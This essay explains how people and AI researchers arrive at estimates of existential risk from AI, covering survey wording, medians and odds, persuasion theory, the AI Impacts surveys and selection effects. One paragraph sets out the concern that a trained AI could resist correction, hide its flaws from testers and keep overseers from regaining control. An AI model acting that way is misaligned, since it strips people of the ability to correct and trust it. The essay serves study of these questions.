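# How people and AI researchers form views on existential risk from AI, and how deliberate attention changes them

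## What it means to hold a view on existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. No such event has happened, so people can't calculate the probability from past cases. They estimate it instead, and one person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). These estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports an estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

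A number like these is a stated view, meaning the answer someone gives to a question. The person may have already held the belief or may have formed it on the spot, and the two look the same to an observer. Answers are easy to get. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, an average of 96% of those who saw a given question answered it, according to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. Thinking longer about the question may change the answer, but it is harder to check whether the new answer is closer to the truth, because the event lies in the future.

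### One name, several questions

To compare two people's p(doom), one has to know what each counted as doom, by when, and on what assumptions. The most widely quoted wording comes from that 2023 survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Some respondents instead received a version with a limit of 100 years, and others received one in which the cause had to be human inability to control advanced AI. The latter version excludes a catastrophe in which people keep control of the AI and use it to engineer a virus.

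The word "disempowerment" makes the question much broader than one about extinction alone. It includes a future in which billions of people live under AI systems they can no longer overrule. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to capture outcomes that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. As the group acknowledges, this makes it impossible to tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. That share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster when they had the chance.

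The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used different definitions. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in such contests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000 and asked for forecasts no further ahead than 2100. A separate question covered "catastrophe", which Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, defined in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. A world in which AI systems rule over eight billion living people would therefore count as an existential disaster in the researcher survey but would not meet either of the tournament's definitions.

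The assumptions in a question can matter as much as its definitions. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put the survey's open-ended wording to an audience at Harvard, but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). This made the answers conditional forecasts of how likely disaster is if nobody steps in.

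Imagine one person with settled and perfectly consistent beliefs. She puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 30% if the companies go unimpeded and at 5% if governments or others intervene, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody intervenes. Her overall figure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. Of those 20 points she places 12 before 2100, and only 3 of the 12 are extinction. She will answer 30% at Harvard, 20% in the survey and 3% in the tournament without changing her mind about anything. (Wording can also move answers when the meaning stays the same, which psychologists call a framing effect.)

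### The arguments on each side

Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at every intellectual task, and the case for concern starts from the possibility that they succeed. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its goals line by line, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, which Grace and colleagues put to their respondents, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Slightly wrong goals would matter little if people could always correct them, but instrumental convergence suggests they might not be able to. This is the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining money, computers and influence, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. Such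 a system would have a reason to resist correction, and to hide from its testers that it needed any. If it were also more capable than its overseers, it might succeed, and it would then have the same reason to stop them from ever regaining control.

Sceptics reject different steps of this argument. Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about the common objections. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, in which case instrumental convergence would not apply to them. 35% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. That objection reflects a more general trust that engineers will find and fix faults in testing and keep a human in charge during use. 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Others accept that the risk is possible but rank it below existing harms.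 One respondent named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the pressing risk.

People who give one of these replies often give others. In Field's data, people who saw AI as a tool also tended to trust that it could be switched off and to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the replies don't always go together. While 43% called the risks overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least roughly a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. A single scale from calm to alarmed therefore can't fully describe a person's view. Events can also weaken some replies more than others. The reply that advanced AI is far off weakens whenever AI progresses faster than expected, and Kestin and Soares point to systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected it. The reply that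 ranks present harms first does not depend on timing in the same way.

### Medians, means and odds

Suppose five people give a p(doom) of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 15.6%. The 60% answer accounts for most of the gap. If that person moves to 90%, the mean rises to 21.6% and the median stays at 5%. Real samples are skewed in the same way. For their question without a time limit, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a headline writer could correctly use either.

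A median can also move when nobody has changed their mind. If the people at 1% and 2% decline the survey because they find the topic silly, the median of those who remain is 10%. This distortion is called non-response bias, and it arises when people who decline differ in their views from people who answer. It is one kind of selection effect, which is a difference between groups caused by who joined them rather than by the effect of joining. For example, the people who attend a lecture on AI risk may already have been worried before the lecture.

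Changes in one person's view are better measured in odds than in percentage points, which mislead at the low end of the scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1:19, and 20% is 1:4, so someone who goes from 5% to 20% has multiplied the odds by 19/4, or 4.75. Someone who goes from 50% to 65% has also moved by 15 points, but has multiplied the odds by less than 2.

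The reason for preferring odds is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the feared outcome is coming than if it is not. If three people who start at 1%, 5% and 50% see the same piece of evidence, with a ratio of 4.75, they end near 4.6%, at 20% and near 83% respectively. Their estimates rise by about 4, 15 and 33 percentage points, even though all three have learned the same thing.

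Answer formats can also hide this. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". A rise from 1% to 4% stays inside that range and goes unseen, though it multiplies the odds by about 4, while a rise from 50% to 70% shows up clearly but multiplies them by only 2.3. Odds have limits too. A change from 0% can't be expressed as a multiple of the starting odds, and AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% or 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Odds are the better measure of how much someone's view has changed, but percentage points are more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, since 15 points of extra risk are equally bad wherever they start.

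### Deliberate attention, and a theory of what it does

Deliberate attention is time and effort spent reading about existential risk from AI, discussing it, forecasting it or working through the arguments. A career spent making image classifiers faster does not count, and neither does glancing at a headline about the risk.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) presents a theory from social psychology of how such effort affects opinions. The theory was meant to explain why decades of experiments on persuasion had given contradictory results. Expert speakers, for instance, sometimes persuaded listeners, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made listeners less likely to agree. The theory assumes that people want correct attitudes but cannot scrutinise every message they receive. A message's effect therefore depends on whether the person has both the motivation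 and the ability to think it through. Motivation comes from sources such as personal relevance, a sense of responsibility, or a general taste for hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on prior knowledge, a comprehensible message and freedom from distraction.

A person who has both the motivation and the ability to think about a message will relate its arguments to what they already know and judge their merits, which Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration. If this produces mostly favourable thoughts and the person retains them, their attitude moves towards the message. If the thoughts are mostly unfavourable, it moves away, so a weak argument can persuade an attentive audience less than a bored one. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. A person who lacks the motivation or the ability takes the peripheral route and relies on cues such as the speaker's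 expertise or charm, or the number of arguments. If there are no cues, the person keeps their old attitude. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most people fall somewhere between them on most topics.

The same fact can affect people's views in different ways. When a famous AI scientist warns of extinction, a reader in a hurry may respond with deference, which means taking a view because others hold it, without checking the reasons. Another reader may treat the scientist's fame as a reason to spend an evening studying the arguments.

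Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer, guide behaviour better and resist counter-arguments better, but not that they will be true. Elaboration can be biased, especially when a possible conclusion is threatening, as when parents decide whether their children are delinquents. Petty and Cacioppo add that even someone who seeks the truth impartially may fail to reach it.

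One of the theory's core findings is that people with a high need for cognition respond more strongly to the difference between good and bad arguments. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, tested this on 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but need for cognition made no reliable difference, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* describes a replication with a revised procedure, at nine sites with 1,219 participants, that did find the effect. It was much smaller than in the original study and accounted for at most about 2.5% of the variation in responses. The theory is therefore a reasonable source of expectations about groups but a poor guide to any one person. Applying it to p(doom) also requires a small extrapolation, because Petty and Cacioppo use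 "attitude" to mean a general evaluation of something, whereas p(doom) is a probability.

With that allowance, the theory gives fairly definite predictions. Many people have had little reason to think about existential risk from AI, and many lack the background to do so. Even among the experts in Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", and it is hard to weigh an argument without knowing its central step. People in this position should base their answers on cues, such as what colleagues seem to think or who gave the last talk they heard, so their answers should shift easily and drift back easily. People who have worked through the arguments should be harder to move in either direction, and any change in their views should last. The theory gives no reason to expect that attention raises p(doom) in general, because its effect depends on how good the arguments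 look to the person weighing them.

Members of the Harvard audience answered the same questions before and after a talk by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and a moderated conversation that included objections. Kestin and Soares found that of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none went up and 2 went down. This could be because newcomers are easier to sway, or because they were sensibly taking in arguments that the experts had heard years before. The second survey came straight after the event, too soon to distinguish opinions borrowed from a confident speaker from those reached by thinking. Asking the same people again some months later would help, as would giving half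 of a similar audience deliberately weak arguments to see whether their views changed just as much.

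## How much thought AI researchers have given the question, and whether it predicts their answers

AI researchers can be excellent at building AI systems without having spent an hour studying where those systems might lead. People often treat researchers' estimates of existential risk as expert opinion because researchers build the systems. AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers how large they think the risk is and how much they had thought about the subject beforehand.

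### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions barely change, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round as a rerun of the previous two. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of those contacted, 738 people, or 17%, responded, according to the October 2025 journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, which compares the rounds.

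For the 2023 survey, the team added four more venues and emailed 20,066 authors. About 1,600 of the emails failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a small trial, people promised $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than people promised nothing, so the team offered $50 to everyone.

Respondents faced two kinds of question about extreme outcomes. All of them had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 points of probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, picked at random. Grace and colleagues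 report these results:

| Question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
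| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016. But when Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes in 2019, the median for the worst one was 2%, as Grace and colleagues note.

The table also shows a median estimate of 10% for a catastrophe from loss of control, but only 5% for an AI catastrophe from any cause. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the possible causes. Different people answered the two versions, but they were randomly assigned, and the same gap appeared in both years. Perhaps naming a mechanism made disaster easier to picture. Whatever the reason, the gap suggests that many respondents were working out an answer as they read, since an estimate they already held should not depend on which version they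 got.

### How much thought respondents reported

Grace and colleagues asked every respondent how much thought they had given in the past "to social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Each of the five possible answers came with an example, which AI Impacts quotes in full:

| Answer | Example | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." | about 23%, together with "a little" |
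| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" | (see above) |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" | about 35% |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" | about 32% |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" | 10.3% |

Only the 10.3% figure was published as a percentage. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues put 621 people in the bottom two categories and 1,113 in the top two. The other shares are estimates based on those counts, assuming that nearly all of the 2,650 people who finished the survey answered this question.

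On these figures, about four in ten researchers said they had thought enough about social impacts to have their own views, and nearly a quarter had done little more than chat about them. The true amount of thought about existential risk is probably lower. "Social impacts" includes unemployment, inequality and propaganda, so someone who has spent years studying the future of work could truthfully choose the top answer without ever having considered extinction. People also rated themselves, and "enough to have my own views" can mean a month of reading or a few hours of thought. On a similar question, Grace and colleagues found that an even smaller share, 7.6%, said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive.

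On the direct questions, researchers who had thought very little or a little about the issue gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave 9%. That nearly doubles the odds, from 1:19 to about 1:10. The gap is real but not large, and the median differed just as much by where respondents took their first degree, an unrelated characteristic. Those who studied in Asia gave 10%, and those who studied in Europe or North America gave 5%. On the question about five long-run outcomes, those who had thought more and those who had thought less both gave a median of 5% to the worst outcome.

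One table in the preprint appears to show a much larger difference, but its figures can't be right. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. If 71% of a group are above 10%, the group's median must be above 10% too, yet the next table in the same appendix gives it as 5%. The totals are also implausible. 71% of 1,113 people and 34% of 621 people add up to about 1,000, but only about 1,030 people in the whole sample (38%) gave the worst outcome a chance of 10% or more. That would leave about 30 of the 900 or so who had thought "a moderate amount", or about 3%, far below the groups on either side. The medians are a safer guide, and they put the difference between zero and four percentage points.

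### Enthusiasts, or a default answer

AI Impacts takes the 5% median among people who had thought little about the question as evidence that the result is not due to enthusiasts. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to spend about 15 minutes on the survey out of worry about them.

A harsher test gives the same result. If all of the 10.3% who called the subject a particular interest gave figures above the median, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original sample. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that percentile is still 5% for the direct questions. So even if people with a particular interest were heavily overrepresented, they could not have produced the headline figure.

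That leaves open where the 5% comes from. If people who can't remember considering the subject give the same number as people with settled views, respondents may simply be choosing a probability that sounds modest and responsible without ruling anything out. This is compatible with AI Impacts' argument, since enthusiasts may have little effect on the median while many of the people who determine it are improvising their answers.

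Other answers in the survey also seem improvised. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. One explanation they consider is that the respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and that thinking about concrete examples shifted their expectations for occupations as a whole. If so, a minute or two of thought moved their forecasts by decades.

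Researchers' opinions about other people's worries are also hard to reconcile with a firmly held estimate of 5%. When Grace and colleagues asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A respondent can consistently hold both opinions, for instance by thinking that the public fears the wrong disaster. But if most researchers had weighed the arguments and arrived at 5%, fewer would probably attribute concern to misunderstandings.

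The answers varied widely, which is evidence against a default answer. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of 10% or more, and one in ten gave the worst outcome at least a 25% chance. On the direct question without a time limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. If respondents had a default, it was a loose habit of choosing fairly small round numbers, and many didn't follow it.

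The survey data could tell us more about this than the published tables do. Every respondent answered both the question about five long-run outcomes and one of the direct questions, which ask about much the same thing. People with a real opinion should give similar numbers both times. If the two numbers matched much less closely among people who had thought very little about the subject than among those who had thought a lot, that would be good evidence that the first group was making up answers on the spot. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so anyone can check this.

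### A stable median while expectations moved

Companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Over that period, the year by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. The wording was the same in both survey rounds. The median answers to the risk questions didn't change.

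The risk answers may still be connected to beliefs about AI, because a person can consistently forecast that high-level machine intelligence will arrive 13 years sooner without changing their risk estimate. Respondents answer the question about five outcomes on the assumption that it arrives eventually, so the date need not matter. The direct questions either have no time limit or cover 100 years, and 2047 and 2060 both fall well within a century. People do link timing to risk by arguing that if advanced AI comes sooner, there is less time to learn how to control it. Respondents who found that persuasive should have raised their estimates, and apparently not many did.

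A median can also stay the same while opinions shift if many people give the same round number. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 40 answer 1%, 25 answer 5% and 35 answer 30%. If 14 people move from 1% to 30%, the mean rises by about four points but the median is still 5%. In the actual survey, the mean chance given to an extremely bad outcome unexpectedly fell, from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The means for the direct questions hardly changed. Some of the fall may reflect differences in who finished the survey rather than changed opinions, since Grace and colleagues report that only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, against 95% in 2023.

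The direct questions got only 149 and 162 answers in 2022, so a third large round would help. Grace ran one in 2024. An FAQ that AI Impacts posted in October 2025 said its results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared by June 2026. The latest published answers to these risk questions therefore date from October 2023.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% chose "somewhat slower" and 39% wanted faster progress. An increase from 35% to more than half would be considerable, but the figures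 show a trend only if the surveys reached similar people and offered similar options. People may answer differently when choosing between slowing down, stopping and carrying on than when asked which speed would make them optimistic. Neither figure measures p(doom), because a researcher may want to slow down over fake videos or lost jobs and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Objections to the survey, and Grace's replies

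The most obvious objection is non-response bias, since 85% of the people the team reached did not take part.

Grace replies that most people who declined the survey could not have known it asked about risk, because the invitation did not mention it. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. Hardly anyone who began answering gave up, which suggests that the subject did not put people off. The 2016 round had a somewhat higher response rate and the same median for extremely bad outcomes. In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, including some associated with AI safety, and saw no pattern in the response rates, but calls this trial far from a careful experiment.

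The team also looked up details about people who had not responded. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, which would bias the results a little, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who took their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher risk estimates, so a sample that included them at the usual rate might have been slightly more worried.

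These are decent reasons to doubt a large bias, but a fairly small one would be enough to move the median below 5%. On the question about five outcomes, 42% of respondents gave the worst one less than 5%. If respondents are 15% of the population, the population median drops below 5% once just over 51% of the non-respondents would have answered that low:

0.15 × 42% + 0.85 × 51.4% = 50%

So the overall median would fall below 5% if non-respondents were only about nine percentage points more likely than respondents to answer below 5%. Grace has a little evidence on whether they are. In 2024 the team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as distant risks drawing attention away from present ones. Grace roughly guesses that such objectors might be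 a tenth of all non-respondents, and thinks even that is unlikely. If they are a tenth, all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then 48% of non-respondents would be below 5% and the overall median would not fall below 5%. If the objectors were a sixth of non-respondents, as they were of the 12 who used the link, the median would fall just below 5%.

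How much this matters depends on how someone uses the figure. If the true median is 3% or 4%, it is wrong to say that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, but we can still conclude that many researchers take the possibility seriously. For the true median to be close to zero, the people who answered would have to differ much more from those who did not.

Grace largely accepts the objection that the questions leave the disaster vague, and warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Answers about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to answers about extinction or disempowerment, which is indirect evidence that respondents were mostly imagining events on that scale in both cases. But other answers give little sign of what would cause such an event. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and respondents considered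 "take actions to attain power" the least likely. It was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance, although instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems will seek power. An unlikely trait can still support a risk of 5% or 10%, so these answers are consistent. But a respondent's 5% might reflect a takeover, an engineered virus or a vague sense that anything could happen.

Some critics reject the exercise because they think researchers have no sound technical basis for such a probability. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but defends collecting them. The survey disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, whether or not the worries are justified. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate, and Grace would rather they knew what a large group of fairly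 well-informed people thinks than relied on the decision-maker's unspoken guess. These are good reasons to survey researchers' opinions, but they give less support to using the median as a forecast.

Some people who answer "5%" may be carelessly writing a far smaller number. Other researchers have found that members of the public give drastically lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning. Grace points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Grace adds that people who think about AI risk for a long time must come across many other rare dangers. If such comparisons lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about AI risk should give lower figures than the rest, but they give the same or higher ones. This argument assumes that the two groups would otherwise have had similar views, which may not be true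 because people choose what to think about.

### How selection can look like an effect of study

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people who think a lot about the subject may do so because it already concerns them.

Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 begin with a p(doom) of 20% and 900 with one of 5%. Worried people are more inclined to read about what worries them, so half of those at 20% study the question, and only a tenth of those at 5%. Suppose also that nobody's estimate changes as a result. The people who studied are then 50 researchers at 20% and 90 at 5%, and their average is

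(50 × 20% + 90 × 5%) / 140 = 10.4%

Everyone else averages

(50 × 20% + 810 × 5%) / 860 = 5.9%

A survey taken afterwards would find that researchers who had studied the question were nearly twice as worried as those who had not, even though studying it had not changed anyone's views.

Studying the question could even have lowered people's estimates without the survey showing it. If reading had brought the 50 worried researchers down from 20% to 15%, those who had studied the question would average 8.6%, still well above 5.9%. So we can't tell from the comparison whether thinking about the question raises estimates, lowers them or has no effect.

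In this example the median is 5% in both groups, whereas the real survey found medians of 9% and 5%. Selection can produce that pattern too, if starting views are more spread out:

| Starting p(doom) | Researchers | Share who study | Studied | Did not study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| 5% | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| 10% | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |

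The median for all 1,000 researchers is 5%. It is 10% among the 370 who studied the question and 5% among the 630 who did not, close to what Grace and colleagues found. Again, nobody has changed their mind. The shares who study the question are invented but plausible, since about 42% of the real respondents said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

None of this proves that selection explains the gap. Selection could also work in the opposite direction, if sceptics read up on the subject to refute it. Memory could also distort the answers, because someone who looked into the question years ago, dismissed the risk and forgot about it might now tick "a little". To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what people thought before they studied the subject, or to randomly assign who studies it, as Field did on a small scale with short reading passages.

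### Knowing the vocabulary

Field's survey asked people how well they knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, rather than how much they had thought about existential risk from AI. They answered on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Familiarity with specific terms is harder to exaggerate than a general claim to have thought about something. The 111 respondents were about 10% of the people Field emailed, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge programme for AI safety researchers.

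Many respondents knew little about the safety terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, and 63% for instrumental convergence. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

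In the body of Field's paper, 21% is the share of researchers who knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well. The abstract instead states that only 21% had heard of it. At least 37% must have heard of it, because that many knew at least a little about it. Quoting the abstract therefore understates how familiar researchers were with the term.

In the sample, 43% had at most heard of the machine learning term "empirical risk minimisation", the standard name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data. Many of them must do this in their work, so people can know an idea without knowing what specialists call it. Similarly, plenty of researchers who don't recognise the term "instrumental convergence" will have met the idea that a machine with a goal might resist being switched off, even if only in a film. Field's scores therefore measure contact with a particular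 literature better than they measure thought.

That contact is weakly associated with opinion. Researchers who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation is −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 5%, the share of the variation in answers that is associated with knowing the term.

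A handful of people may account for much of even the 5%. Field reports that 9.3% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship. Their average answers to all nine opinion statements are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven respondents. They tended to disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. They also knew the safety vocabulary much better than the others, as one would expect given the fellowship's focus.

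A rough calculation shows what such a group can do to a correlation. Say that safety researchers are 8% of the sample and score 2 points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, which is an assumption. They score about 1.76 points lower on whether the risks are overstated. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread, is 1.19 for the opinion, and suppose it is 1.2 for familiarity. Now assume that among all the other respondents, knowing the term has no connection with opinion whatsoever. The correlation in the full sample is still

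−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.76) / (1.2 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

That accounts for most of the −0.23 correlation. The fellows are also clearly self-selected, since people apply to work on AI safety largely because the risks already concern them, and they learn the vocabulary after they join. Recalculating the correlation for the academics alone would show whether, among researchers who never chose safety as a career, those who know the argument are more concerned.

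## How people produce an answer they had not thought about

Someone who has never considered whether AI could end humanity can still estimate the probability in under a minute. They first decide what the question means. A few thoughts about AI then come to mind, usually far fewer than they could list in an hour. They form an overall impression from these thoughts and convert it into the required format, such as a percentage. A change at any of these steps can change the answer, even if the person has learned nothing new about AI.

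### Random answers and sampled thoughts

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, for instance on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On that question, people's answers matched about as weakly over four years as over two. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the match should have been weaker over the longer period. The pattern fitted a public in which a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered as if at random. Researchers call these seemingly random answers non-attitudes.

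The same test would work for AI. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people every six months whether AI will escape human control this century. If 20 have a firm view and 80 answer yes or no at random, about 60 will give the same answer in any two rounds, however far apart. If instead everyone has a real view and a random one in five people reverse theirs every six months, 80 will give the same answer after six months and about 68 after a year.

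People with steady opinions may still give unstable answers. Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions caused much of the instability, because people may be unsure which answer option fits their opinion.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains the switching differently. In Zaller's model, the more attention people pay to a subject, the more messages they receive about it. They accept most of these messages but reject those they recognise as clashing with their values. Recognising a clash takes knowledge, so people who know little accept conflicting messages from all sides. Each accepted message becomes a "consideration", a reason to lean one way or the other. When asked a question, people sample the considerations that are easiest to retrieve, often the most recent, and answer with the average.

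Suppose a woman has picked up ten considerations about AI. Four are alarming, such as a film about killer robots and a famous scientist's warning, and six are reassuring, such as a chatbot's silly mistakes. When a pollster asks whether AI threatens humanity's survival, she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. Her chance of saying yes is one in three. If the pollster calls again next month and she again thinks of three at random, the chance that she gives a different answer is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%. If she watched the robot film the night before and is certain to think of it, her chance of saying yes rises to 58%. If she considered all ten, she would say no every time.

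In this model, thinking for longer makes a person's answer steadier by bringing it closer to the balance of everything she has accepted, but it doesn't correct a bad selection of messages. The model also implies that her answers mean something on average, whereas even the average of a hundred answers from one of Converse's coin-tossers would be noise.

In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, more English words have K as their third letter than as their first, but most people think the reverse because it is easier to search memory by first letter. Nobody can remember an extinction caused by AI, so people relying on availability have to judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it. A robot army is much easier to picture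 than people gradually handing companies, armies and courts over to AI systems until they can't take them back, so they will tend to rate the gradual handover as less likely, whatever the arguments for it.

A second shortcut is the affect heuristic, which means judging a risk by how one feels about its source. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits. People then tended to rate its risks as lower, although they had been told nothing about them. Under time pressure, people were more inclined to rate risks as low when they rated benefits as high, and the reverse. A student whom a chatbot has just helped to pass statistics might therefore give a low p(doom) because they feel warmly toward AI.

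### What comes to mind when nobody mentions extinction

A survey question is itself a message about its topic, and respondents receive it just before they answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers after reading the questions. He argued that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

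The survey's design makes it possible to check this. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents, assigned at random by the software, answered a question about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. If passing thoughts matter much, the two halves should give different extinction estimates. Either half could give the higher ones, since thinking about misinformation might distract people from extinction or make them gloomier about AI.

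Surveys can also avoid Dietterich's objection by letting researchers name their own worries. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 written answers (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk.

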